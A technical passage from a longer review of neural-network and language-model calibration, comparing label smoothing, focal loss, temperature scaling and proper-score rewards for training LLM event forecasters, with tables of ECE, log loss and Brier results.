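The theory sets a limit, but trained models may not come close to it, and Gemma2-2B is hard to reconcile with the theory. Although Gemma2-2B is small and has a very large vocabulary, without smoothing it was the most overconfident model on MMLU. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to soft-capping, a step in Gemma2 that keeps the logits within a fixed range. But capping the logits should make extreme probabilities harder to reach, so the cause remains unclear.

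A follow-up study, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), extends the tests to 42 languages on one version of MMLU and 29 on a harder one. Tuning the models on high-resource languages also raised their confidence in languages absent from the tuning data, such as Yoruba, with little or no gain in accuracy. On the 42-language test, tuning Gemma2-2B on OpenHermes raised its ECE from 0.051 to 0.317, and label smoothing brought it down to 0.044.

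For Llama-3.1-8B, the same training raised ECE from 0.023 to 0.071 without smoothing and to 0.032 with it. The gains on the harder test were often small. Llama's ECE, for example, fell from 0.159 to 0.153. Ordinary tuning improved Mistral-7B's calibration on that test, lowering its ECE from 0.150 to 0.132. The follow-up supports the earlier results, but it isn't an independent replication.

Other work suggests that fine-tuning does not reliably damage every kind of confidence score. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared the first and last epochs of fine-tuning across 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score. The scores got worse in 110 combinations, but only two of those declines were statistically significant. The paper reports PRR, which normally measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model could become much more overconfident without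 changing that ranking, so this result does not contradict the rise in ECE.

### Training on what a model already knows

If instruction tuning causes overconfidence through overfitting, some training examples may contribute more than others. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested this by sorting questions by whether the model could already answer them. They tuned Llama3-8B on equal-sized sets from OpenBookQA, a collection of elementary science questions, and varied the share of known questions from none to all. Calibration was worse when more questions were known, both on OpenBookQA and on two other tests.

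Accuracy and confidence rose together on unknown questions, but on known questions accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept climbing. This resembles what Thulasidasan and colleagues saw in image classifiers, except that a language model can answer many of the questions correctly before this training begins, so its accuracy has less room to grow. Developers of forecasting models could run into the same problem if they train on past events whose outcomes were already in the model's earlier training data.

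Deleting a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues instead kept all the questions and applied a regulariser only where the model's log loss was below a threshold that they updated during training. With label smoothing as the regulariser, ECE fell from 11.2% to 2.5% on OpenBookQA, from 16.5% to 4.8% on ARC-Challenge and from 20.5% to 8.9% on Winogrande, a small set of pronoun puzzles. Accuracy rose slightly on all three.

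Applying the regulariser to every question, or to a random selection as large as the set of known questions, reduced accuracy. Applying it only to known questions comes closer to correcting overconfidence where it arises, but the evidence for better calibration is still ECE with ten bins, and errors within a bin can cancel. The models tested had at most 13 billion parameters.

*Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also finds problems with treating every prediction alike. Adding an entropy bonus to fine-tuning raised uncertainty both on the fifth of tokens that were already most uncertain and on the rest, which often included names and numbers that the model should state confidently. Restricting the bonus to the uncertain fifth gave significantly better results on unfamiliar tests of knowledge. Wang and colleagues instead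 regularised the examples that were already easy for the model. A penalty on known answers is meant to keep confidence from exceeding accuracy, while an entropy bonus on uncertain tokens is meant to preserve a range of reasoning paths.

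## How they compare with recalibration after training

Most of the results so far compare a regularised network with an ordinary one that has not been recalibrated. But a developer can also recalibrate the ordinary network on held-out cases after training. A fair comparison therefore requires training two networks that differ only in the regulariser, recalibrating both on the same held-out data, and scoring both on a separate test set.

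Recalibration can reverse the ranking. In the earlier example of easy and hard cases, a classifier's top answer was right 99% of the time on the easy half and 70% on the hard half. The overfitted network gave its top answer 99.9% and 95%, and the regularised network gave 87% and 82%. Fitting the best single temperature to each network has these effects:

| Network | Log loss before | Fitted temperature | Confidence after | Log loss after |
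|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 0.502 | 2.3 | 95.4% and 78.5% | 0.354 |
| Regularised | 0.406 | 0.94 | 88.3% and 83.4% | 0.405 |

The lowest possible log loss here is 0.333. The overfitted network's logits are 6.9 for easy cases and 2.9 for hard ones, so they stay well apart after temperature scaling shrinks them. The regularised network's logits are 1.9 and 1.5. Its average confidence already equals its accuracy, so temperature scaling changes almost nothing, and the network remains underconfident on easy cases and overconfident on hard ones.

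### Other ways to recalibrate

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for support vector machines, fits two numbers, a and b, and converts a yes/no model's logit z to the sigmoid of az + b. Temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. Adding b shifts every forecast in the same direction, so Platt scaling can correct forecasts of 50%, which temperature scaling leaves unchanged.

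Isotonic regression groups the held-out forecasts so that the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises, then replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its group. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same grouping method to choose the bins of a reliability diagram.

Histogram binning fixes the bins in advance and replaces every forecast in a bin with the share of that bin's held-out events that happened. If a bin contains equal numbers of 1% and 9% events, all of them become 5%. Both binning and isotonic regression can produce false certainty. If a group contains 50 held-out events, each with a true probability of 2%, there is a 36% chance that none of them happened, and the recalibrated forecast for that group is then 0%.

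The best recalibration method depends on the regulariser. On yes/no questions, the distortion from focal loss is almost exactly a temperature, so temperature scaling can remove it. No single temperature reverses label smoothing. With α = 0.1, a temperature of 0.83 corrects the forecast for a 90% event but lowers the forecast for a 0.1% event only from 5.09% to 2.8%. Given unlimited held-out data, isotonic regression could undo either distortion, because both population minimisers keep yes/no forecasts in the right order. The choice between these losses would then not matter. Any advantage or harm that remains after recalibration must therefore come from what a real network learns from limited data.

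### Cross-entropy catches up on photographs

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, compared cross-entropy with label smoothing, focal loss and an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the absolute logits to the loss. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They also trained an eight-layer network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from 20 online discussion groups. The table gives the top-class ECE in percent, averaged over five runs:

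| Dataset | Recalibration | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | None | 3.03 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| | Temperature | 0.72 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| | Binning | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 6.43 | 2.72 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| | Temperature | 0.95 | 2.54 | 2.71 | 1.39 |
| | Binning | 0.74 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 19.53 | 2.27 | 8.07 | 2.34 |
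| | Temperature | 1.35 | 1.37 | 3.92 | 2.14 |
| | Binning | 1.27 | 2.01 | 1.56 | 1.83 |
| 20 Newsgroups | None | 20.82 | 5.85 | 13.31 | 3.82 |
| | Temperature | 3.11 | 5.22 | 2.71 | 3.77 |
| | Binning | 2.52 | 2.67 | 2.61 | 3.16 |

Cross-entropy had the worst ECE on every dataset before recalibration. After temperature scaling, it had the best on all three sets of photographs, although its lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 was far smaller than the variation between runs. On the remaining dataset, 20 Newsgroups, the L1 penalty did better.

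The fitted temperatures resemble those in the invented example. They ranged from 1.82 to 4.18 for cross-entropy and from 0.96 to 1.11 for label smoothing. Temperature scaling therefore barely changed the smoothed network on CIFAR-10, where its ECE fell from 2.72% to 2.54%. Wang and colleagues found that the regularised networks were still overconfident on their less certain predictions, with or without temperature scaling. They conclude that the regularisers mainly matched average confidence to average accuracy.

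They chose each regulariser's strength by its ECE on the test data. This favours the regularisers, since a developer cannot tune on outcomes that are not yet known. But they measured this ECE before recalibration, and a weaker setting might have done better afterwards. When they fitted the best temperature at each stage of training, larger smoothing weights gave a higher ECE. The comparison is therefore good evidence against smoothing heavily enough to remove the raw calibration error and then applying a temperature, but weaker evidence about mild smoothing.

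The best strength also varied widely. For label smoothing it was 0.01 on SVHN, 0.05 on CIFAR-10, and 0.09, the largest weight tested, on CIFAR-100 and 20 Newsgroups. In experiments with 3,000 to 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the best strength of each regulariser fell as more data made the network more accurate. Small changes in strength could raise ECE considerably.

A developer who uses a regulariser still needs held-out data to choose its strength. Temperature scaling reached a low ECE with few validation examples, while histogram binning needed more. The number of examples matters in forecasting, where held-out data means questions that have already resolved.

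ECE also doesn't measure some of the drawbacks of these methods. On 20 Newsgroups, the focal loss setting with the lowest ECE reduced accuracy from 73% to 59%. An evaluator needs a proper score to find out which network is more useful after recalibration.

### The comparison by log loss

Horowitz and Gal make that comparison in a preprint from October 2026. They tested cross-entropy and seven training methods, including their own, on eleven combinations of dataset and network. They chose every method's settings by log loss on validation data and fitted the temperatures on the same data. Some of the log losses before and after temperature scaling were:

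| Task and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207 → 0.186 | 0.229 → 0.219 | 0.182 → 0.181 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.197 → 0.158 | 0.184 → 0.183 | 0.157 → 0.157 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.878 → 0.849 | 0.897 → 0.895 | 0.846 → 0.845 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.879 → 0.807 | 0.839 → 0.837 | 0.768 → 0.768 |
| Covertype (forest data) | 0.252 → 0.248 | 0.277 → 0.259 | 0.365 → 0.293 |
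| 20 Newsgroups | 0.813 → 0.731 | 0.641 → 0.636 | 0.785 → 0.707 |

With WideResNet, a network with fewer but wider layers, label smoothing did better than cross-entropy before temperature scaling but worse afterwards. After scaling, smoothing had worse log loss than cross-entropy on seven of the eight image and tabular tasks. Scaling also reduced the gap in calibration error (ECE) between the best and worst methods on CIFAR, from 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on the dataset and network, to between 0.5 and 1.1 points. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, could therefore provide most of the ECE benefit of lowering confidence during training.

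The result on 20 Newsgroups is the strongest evidence against rejecting label smoothing altogether. After scaling, the smoothed network had a log loss of 0.636, compared with 0.731 for the network trained with cross-entropy. It was also more accurate, at 83.2% compared with 76.9%, though its ECE after scaling was slightly worse. Smoothing had helped the network learn to tell the posts apart, which recalibration cannot do. Focal loss similarly raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 with WideResNet, from 76.8% to 78.5%, and its log loss remained lower after scaling.

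Such gains are hard to predict. Wang and colleagues, using a different network, found that smoothing left accuracy on 20 Newsgroups unchanged at about 73%. A practical approach is to tune the regulariser's strength like any other setting, include zero among the options, and choose by log loss after recalibration. Horowitz and Gal chose by log loss before recalibration, which may still have favoured settings that lower confidence too much. Choosing by ECE would have been worse. When they tried it with their own method, ECE improved by 0.85 points on average, but log loss rose by 0.017.

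NeSCal pulls the predictions for similar inputs closer together. In the paper that introduced it, it had the lowest log loss after scaling in seven of the eight image and tabular tasks. The comparison was not quite even, because on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 the search covered 30 combinations of settings for NeSCal and only two weights for label smoothing.

NeSCal suggests that training can do better than any single temperature when a network is overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others. On artificial data with this pattern, NeSCal came closer to the true probabilities than any single temperature, even one chosen using the test data. On another artificial dataset, where the errors were all in the same direction, the temperature did better.

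More flexible recalibration closed part of the gap between smoothing and cross-entropy. Horowitz and Gal also tried Dirichlet calibration, which fits a matrix of weights to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, and three methods that adjust a forecast using similar cases. On Covertype, Dirichlet calibration lowered the smoothed network's log loss from 0.259 to 0.248, about equal to cross-entropy with temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, the best of the five methods lowered the smoothed network's loss only to 0.211, still well above 0.186. So the limits of temperature scaling account for most of the gap on Covertype but not on CIFAR-10.

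### Does smoothing lose information?

Wang and colleagues think that regularised networks lose information about which cases are hard. Networks tend to learn easy examples early in training and hard ones later. While the network is fitting the hard examples, the regulariser keeps lowering its confidence on the easy ones, until the two are difficult to tell apart by confidence.

To test this, they recorded the point in training after which the network always classified each example correctly, and treated late learning as a sign of difficulty. With cross-entropy, the largest logits covered a wide range and partly separated the examples learned early from those learned late. With label smoothing and the L1 penalty, the logits were packed together with little separation.

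The narrower range is harmless by itself, since a temperature can widen it again, but the overlap can do harm because recalibration can't separate cases that have the same forecast. If a network gave 84.5% to all the easy and hard cases in the example above, the lowest log loss after recalibration would be 0.431, compared with 0.354 for the overfitted network with a temperature. However, these plots show training examples, and the overlap could be different on new ones.

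The L1 penalty can lose information even with unlimited data. For a yes/no question with one logit and penalty weight α, the forecast that minimises the penalised loss is the true probability moved towards 50% by α, and any probability within α of 50% becomes exactly 50%. With α = 0.05, events with true probabilities of 46% and 54% both get a forecast of 50%, and recalibration cannot separate them.

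Müller and colleagues had already found another sign of lost information in distillation, where a small "student" network learns to imitate the probabilities of a larger "teacher". Label smoothing made the teachers more accurate, but their students did worse. A teacher's probabilities for wrong answers can reflect, for example, that a particular photograph of a cat looks a little like a dog. Smoothing removes much of this detail by pulling examples of each class into the tight clusters described earlier.

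The same loss of information might explain the odd result on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50. The smoothed network was more accurate than the ordinary one (94.6% compared with 93.7%), and its confidence in its top answer had a better refinement score, but its log loss after scaling was much worse. When the top answer is wrong, log loss depends on how much probability the network gave to the right one, which accuracy and the refinement score ignore. If this is the reason, the problem would not arise on a yes/no question, which has only one wrong answer.

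Smoothing may also make likely mistakes harder to recognise, but this is less clear. Singh and colleagues argue that it must, because the penalty is lowest when the model gives every answer the same probability, whatever the input, and so it pushes right and wrong predictions together. But predictions can move in the same direction and remain distinguishable, and with unlimited data smoothing doesn't change refinement on yes/no questions.

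They also derive a formula linking ECE to AUROC, but it replaces the network's accuracy with an expression for a different quantity. For a network that is right 90% of the time and whose confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, that expression gives 59%. Their measurements don't depend on the formula, so the sharp fall in AUROC they found on CIFAR-10 is still a serious warning.

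A lower AUROC matters most in selective classification, where a model abstains on cases in which its confidence is low. A hospital might let a model read the scans on which its confidence is high and send the rest to a radiologist. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of forecasts on a yes/no question, so it can't improve the choice of cases. Xia and colleagues, whose gradient analysis explained why label smoothing makes confidence more uniform, found that smoothing consistently worsened selective classification across several large tasks. Rescaling each case's logits by their overall size recovered much of the loss, so at least some of the information missing from the top probability was still in the logits.

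The newer results are mixed. On CIFAR-100 with WideResNet, Horowitz and Gal measured the error rate on the cases a model keeps as it abstains on more and more of them, then averaged it across levels of abstention. The average was 5.3% with smoothing and 6.1% with cross-entropy, although smoothing had a slightly lower AUROC. Smoothing also had the better refinement score for the top answer in eight of their eleven tasks. That score partly reflects accuracy, so it does not show that smoothing improved the confidence ranking, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that smoothing ruins refinement.

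### Training for more confidence

If penalties on confidence make a network harder to recalibrate, a reward for confidence might make it easier. Wang and colleagues tested this idea with inverse focal loss:

−(1 + q_y)^γ log q_y

Here q_y is again the probability of the correct answer. Unlike ordinary focal loss, the inverse version gives extra weight to examples the network already gets right. On a yes/no question with γ = 1, the forecast that minimises expected loss is 95% when the true probability is 90%, and about 0.05% when it is 0.1%, so the loss produces overconfidence even with unlimited data.

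As expected, inverse focal loss usually gave a higher raw ECE than cross-entropy. After temperature scaling, its ECE was lower on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Cross-entropy was already good on SVHN, and on 20 Newsgroups, the dataset with the fewest training examples, mild ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 gave the best result. With histogram binning, inverse focal loss helped only on CIFAR-100. Even very small negative weights on label smoothing or logit penalties made accuracy collapse or training fail.

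So the best loss to train with before recalibration depends on the task, and more confidence is not always better. A model trained with inverse focal loss also has to be recalibrated, which is a risk for a forecaster who may have too few resolved questions to do it well.

### Penalising calibration error itself

Other methods add an estimate of calibration error to the training loss. Unlike a confidence-capping regulariser, such a penalty can push confidence up as well as down. Horowitz and Gal tested three of them:

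- MMCE takes pairs of cases with similar confidence, multiplies their gaps between confidence and correctness, and adds up the products. Chatterjee and Barber's estimator of calibration error works in a similar way.
- MDCA compares the average probability of each class in a batch of training examples with the share of examples that belong to it.
- s-AvUC penalises right answers given with low confidence and wrong answers given with high confidence, using a gradual boundary between high and low.

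With large batches, the MMCE and MDCA penalties are close to zero when the model gives the true probabilities, so adding them to log loss barely changes the population minimiser. MDCA has to be combined with log loss because a model could also keep the MDCA penalty low by always giving the base rates. But s-AvUC penalises some forecasts that give the true probabilities. If the best available answer has a 55% chance of being right, a model that gives it 55% still incurs a penalty whenever the answer is right.

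All three penalties use training examples, which limits what they can correct. A network that has memorised its training set is right about nearly every example in it, so near-certainty looks well calibrated there. On CIFAR-100 with WideResNet, the penalties gave an ECE between 7.0% and 7.9% before recalibration, compared with 8.2% for cross-entropy, 3.4% for label smoothing and 1.9% for focal loss. After temperature scaling, all three penalties had a slightly worse log loss than cross-entropy. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, s-AvUC and MDCA both reached a log loss of about 1.41, compared with 1.44 for cross-entropy. MDCA may do better with a different loss, because its developers combined it with focal loss or label smoothing, while Horowitz and Gal used it with cross-entropy alone.

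Of the eleven tasks, the closest to event forecasting was the yes/no task of deciding whether an Amazon review is positive. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of focal loss from 13.1% to 1.9%, as one would expect if focal loss distorts yes/no forecasts in nearly the same way as a temperature. It reduced the ECE of label smoothing only from 4.2% to 3.3%. MMCE had an ECE of 0.9% without any recalibration. After each network was recalibrated with the best of five methods, the log losses were 0.201 for MMCE, 0.205 for label smoothing, 0.210 for focal loss and 0.211 for cross-entropy. Horowitz and Gal chose the best method by its test results, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. Label smoothing kept a small advantage over cross-entropy after both were recalibrated, unlike on most of the image tasks.

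## Models trained to forecast real events

Most of the experiments so far used photographs or test questions with known answers, whereas the answer to a forecasting question is recorded only after the event. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, give the example of whether the Trump administration would announce before March 1, 2026 that it was suspending or ending its 50% tariffs on imports from India. The model forecasts as of January 15 and sees only news published by then. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a probability, which is scored against the outcome.

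### How the training works

The procedure comes from *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. All the training questions resolve after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its original training data ends, so it cannot have memorised the answers. A separate language model, which stays fixed during training, reads later news and records whether each event happened. It has no access to the forecasts, and the researchers discard any question it cannot settle with high confidence.

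The reward is the log score, which is the log loss with its sign reversed. The model writes its forecast as a number at the end of a text, so training cannot directly adjust a logit by p − y. *Future-as-Label* uses a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which the model answers the same question several times. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes the text of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the text of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

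Suppose the model gives four forecasts for an event with a true probability of 70%:

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.21 | +0.59 | +0.03 |
| 70% | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| 80% | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 90% | +0.19 | −0.79 | −0.10 |

The honest forecast of 70% has the highest average advantage, as it should under a strictly proper score. On any single question, however, the forecast with the highest advantage is 90% if the event happens and 60% if it does not, so training favours one of those over 70%.

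### One outcome per question

A model trained on the outcomes of real events is slow to learn the difference between a 70% chance and an 80% chance. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 70% has a log score 0.028 better on average than a forecast of 80%, but on a single question it scores either 0.13 worse or 0.41 better. It takes about 300 similar questions for the average difference to reach two standard errors. If the training data contained the true probability, one question would be enough to tell the two forecasts apart.

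In his Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) simulated the two situations using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, treating each answer as a percentage. He trained three versions of a small language model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The first was rewarded for getting close to the answer. For the second, he replaced each answer with 100 or 0, so that an answer of 40, for example, became 100 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. The third was rewarded only for using the right format.

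After 512 examples, the model trained on the known answers got about 75% of the problems exactly right. The model trained on random outcomes averaged about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs, and the one trained only on format got about 67.5%. Levy concludes that training on random outcomes was usually worse than training only on format, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a gap of one standard deviation. Requiring an exact match is also a harsh test of a forecaster, since a model that answers 42% instead of 40% is almost perfectly calibrated but counts as wrong.

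In his first experiment, before the simulation, Levy trained models on the outcomes of resolved questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and they ended up answering 50% to everything. After the simulation, he had more success with the 512 busiest markets on Polymarket, using the current market price as the target instead of the outcome. The trained Qwen models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, agreed with market prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but this comparison does not measure how well they predicted events.

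In a later note, Levy says a flaw in how he scaled the rewards weakens his results on outcome-based training. Larger experiments give better evidence about this kind of training. *Future-as-Label* trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions. On 293 separate questions from Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%, to 0.179, and its ECE fell from 0.218 to 0.104. On 500 questions generated the same way as the training set, its ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.060.

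*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on live forecasts. Each evening, the models searched the web and made forecasts on 500 questions due to resolve the next day, and training used the Brier score once the answers came in. Over eight days, expected calibration error fell gradually on a fixed set of test questions. The researchers dropped questions that had no answer by the following evening, about 36% on average. If events reported late happen more or less often than the others, a model trained this way learns the wrong frequencies.

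Another way to get more from each outcome is to have the model forecast the same event on several dates. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 forecasting tasks this way. Their Brier score is summed over all the possible answers, which makes it twice the usual score on a yes/no question. Training GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on one date per event lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.668, and training on several dates lowered it to 0.626. The extra tasks do not remove the noise in the outcomes, because all the forecasts for an event share the same result.

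Ye and colleagues also tested separately how well the models found evidence and how well they turned it into probabilities. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. Switching from the articles the original model had found to those the trained model had found improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. So most of the improvement came from how the trained model turned evidence into probabilities.

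### Five proper rewards compared

In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues published a comparison of five strictly proper rewards. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions drawn from news events and tested it on another 965, of which 28.5% resolved yes. The training settings were the same except for the reward.

The rewards were the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two scores from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast. Beta scores use a weight function to make errors matter more in some parts of the probability range than in others. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around 50%.

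| Reward | Brier score | ECE | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.5585 | 0.7248 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.5132 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.5185 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.5273 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.5223 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.5536 | 0.7366 |

AUROC here is the probability that the model gave a higher forecast to an event that happened than to one that did not. Always forecasting the base rate of 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204, and the original model did only slightly better.

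The improvement over the original model is well supported. For the Brier reward, it was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.031). The differences between the rewards are much less certain, because the table shows only one training run for each. When Turtel and colleagues trained models with the log and Brier rewards three times each, the log reward had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and the same AUROC.

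The log reward still gave better calibration, with an average ECE of 0.043 compared with 0.066, but its three runs ranged from 0.031 to 0.063. With 965 questions and ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a measured ECE of roughly 0.03 by chance, so the two best runs are about as well calibrated as this test could show.

Beta(8,8) did worst on both Brier score and ECE. The shape of the reward may explain this. Forecasting 10% for an event with a true probability of 1% lowers the expected Beta(8,8) reward by about 0.000003. Forecasting 50% for an event with a true probability of 41%, an error of the same size, lowers it by 0.012. Forecasting the true probability still gives the highest expected reward, as strict properness requires, but when events are unlikely, the difference in reward is too small for a model to learn much from.

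Turtel and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that divides each improvement into less bias (forecasts being too high or too low on average), less noise and more information. The reduction in bias accounted for about 60% of the estimated improvement with both the log and the Brier reward. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often, so the original model had probably overestimated the chance of "yes" on average.

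A regulariser that caps confidence would not correct that kind of error. When most questions resolve no, pulling forecasts towards 50% raises them on average. With a base rate of 28.5%, label smoothing with α = 0.1 would train the model towards an average forecast of 30.7%.

Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software built the dataset. *Future-as-Label* has four authors, all from the same company. The company has an interest in showing that this kind of training works. The August paper's other two authors, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, are academics.

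### Where limits on confidence enter

All five rewards are strictly proper in theory, but the code that applies them often limits confidence. Both papers from Lightning Rod Labs clip forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible log score is −6.9. The clipped reward is still proper but no longer strictly proper, as with the clipped losses discussed earlier.

A small change in the code, limiting the penalty instead of the forecast, can have the opposite effect. If the penalty is limited to 6.9, a forecast of 0% gets a perfect score when the event does not happen and loses 6.9 when it does. For an event with a true probability of 0.2%, the expected loss is 0.0138 for a forecast of 0% and 0.0144 for a forecast of 0.2%, so the limit rewards false certainty. Ye and colleagues mention that a log score with a floor on the probability is not exactly proper. A tighter limit makes 0% the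 best forecast for a wider range of events. Levy allowed no reward below −5, which with 0/1 outcomes would make 0% the best forecast for any event less likely than about 1.8%. With market prices as the target, the problem does not arise in this form.

Training often also includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which keeps the trained model's text close to the original model's. Turtel and colleagues left it out because it trades forecast quality against similarity to the original model. The penalty also preserves some of the original model's overconfidence or underconfidence. With a penalty weight of β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(expected reward/β). If the original model forecasts 60% half the time and 90% the other half, and the true probability is 70%, the expected log reward is 0.13 higher for 60% than for 90%. With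 β = 0.1, the trained model would still forecast 90% about a fifth of the time.

Developers also add entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning, but these usually reward entropy in the generated text. Encouraging varied text does not stop a model from stating extreme probabilities. For example, a model could write a hundred different arguments that all end in 99%. The text would have high entropy, but each forecast would have an entropy of only 0.056 nats, compared with 0.693 for a forecast of 50%.

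A developer would apply the confidence penalty to a written forecast by adding β times the entropy of the stated probability to the log reward, which gives the population minimiser derived earlier. For label smoothing, the developer would score each forecast against 0.95 or 0.05 instead of 1 or 0. Turtel and colleagues compared only strictly proper rewards, so their results do not show whether either change would help.

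### Dividing by the spread of rewards

After subtracting the group's average from the rewards, the original version of GRPO also divides them by the group's standard deviation. This division keeps the order of the answers but changes which forecast scores best on average.

In the example with four forecasts, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.15 if the event happens and 0.52 if it does not. Dividing by these numbers gives feedback from the event not happening much less weight relative to feedback from it happening. The average advantages become −0.64 for 60%, −0.09 for 70%, +0.29 for 80% and +0.44 for 90%, so training now favours 90% even though the true probability is still 70%.

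Ye and colleagues derive the general rule. If outcome k has true probability q_k, and the rewards under that outcome have standard deviation σ_k, then with large groups the model trains as though the probability were proportional to

q_k / (σ_k + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example this turns 70% into 89%.

For yes/no questions the effect can be even stronger. Suppose the forecasts in a group all lie close to p, and the true probability is q. Under any strictly proper score, raising p changes the reward by an amount proportional to 1 − p if the event happens and to −p if it does not. The average is proportional to q − p, which is zero at the honest forecast. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the two amounts into +1 and −1, and the average becomes

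q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

which no longer depends on p. Whenever q is above 50%, training keeps pushing the forecast up until it reaches 100%, or until the spread is so small that ε takes over. The absolute error, the improper loss from the start of this account, has the same slope and the same fault.

Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec showed in 2025 that this division can cause overconfidence on yes/no questions. With more possible answers, it may also flatten the forecasts or shift probability between answers. Ye and colleagues tested it by training GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the log score. With either reward, the division made both scores steadily worse, while the top answer was right about as often. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the forecasts were too extreme.

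Levy's experiments included the division, the flaw he describes in his note. It affects training on random outcomes in a way that it doesn't affect training on known probabilities, so his simulation probably exaggerates the harm done by noise. *Future-as-Label* and the August paper both omitted the division. A developer could hide the resulting overconfidence with a confidence cap, but omitting the division removes the cause.

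### Drift towards certainty

A model trained with a correct reward can still overfit. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite a 2025 paper by Turtel and others and warn that a model trained on outcomes for long enough may forecast probabilities close to 0% or 100%. They take such forecasts as a sign that the model is not really searching and reasoning. The model has probably memorised the training questions, as happens with image classifiers.

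The models in the successful experiments had little chance to do this. *Future-as-Label* trained for 160 steps on batches of 32 questions, a total of 5,120, which is the size of its training set. The August comparison used 200 steps with a batch size of 32. If each batch held 32 questions, the total was 6,400, fewer than the 7,076 available. The models' good calibration is therefore weak evidence that they would stay calibrated after many passes through the same questions.

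Lee and colleagues suggest remedies that include early stopping and using market prices as labels, either alone or with outcomes. They argue that the price is the better label when few similar events exist, and the outcome when there are many. For example, suppose market prices for events with a true probability of 70% are all five points too high. The observed frequency in a group of such events has a typical error of more than five points if the group has fewer than about 84 events. In larger groups, the observed frequency is typically more accurate than the prices, because averaging reduces the random error in outcomes but not an error that all the prices share.

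A model trained only on prices will find it hard to beat the market, so Lee and colleagues propose combining the two. In one version, the developer adds a penalty for the divergence between the market's probability m and the forecast. If the outcome reward is the log score and the penalty λD(m‖p) has weight λ, the best forecast for an event with true probability q is

(q + λm) / (1 + λ)

This is label smoothing with the market price in place of the uniform distribution. Setting λ = 1/9 corresponds to α = 0.1. For an event with a true probability of 0.1% and a market price of 0.5%, a forecast of 0.14% minimizes the expected loss, compared with 5.09% under ordinary smoothing. If the market price equals the true probability, the penalty causes no distortion. However, most questions have no market, and prices in markets with few traders can be unreliable. Lee and colleagues would reduce the weight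 of the penalty for those markets.

### Which way forecasters err

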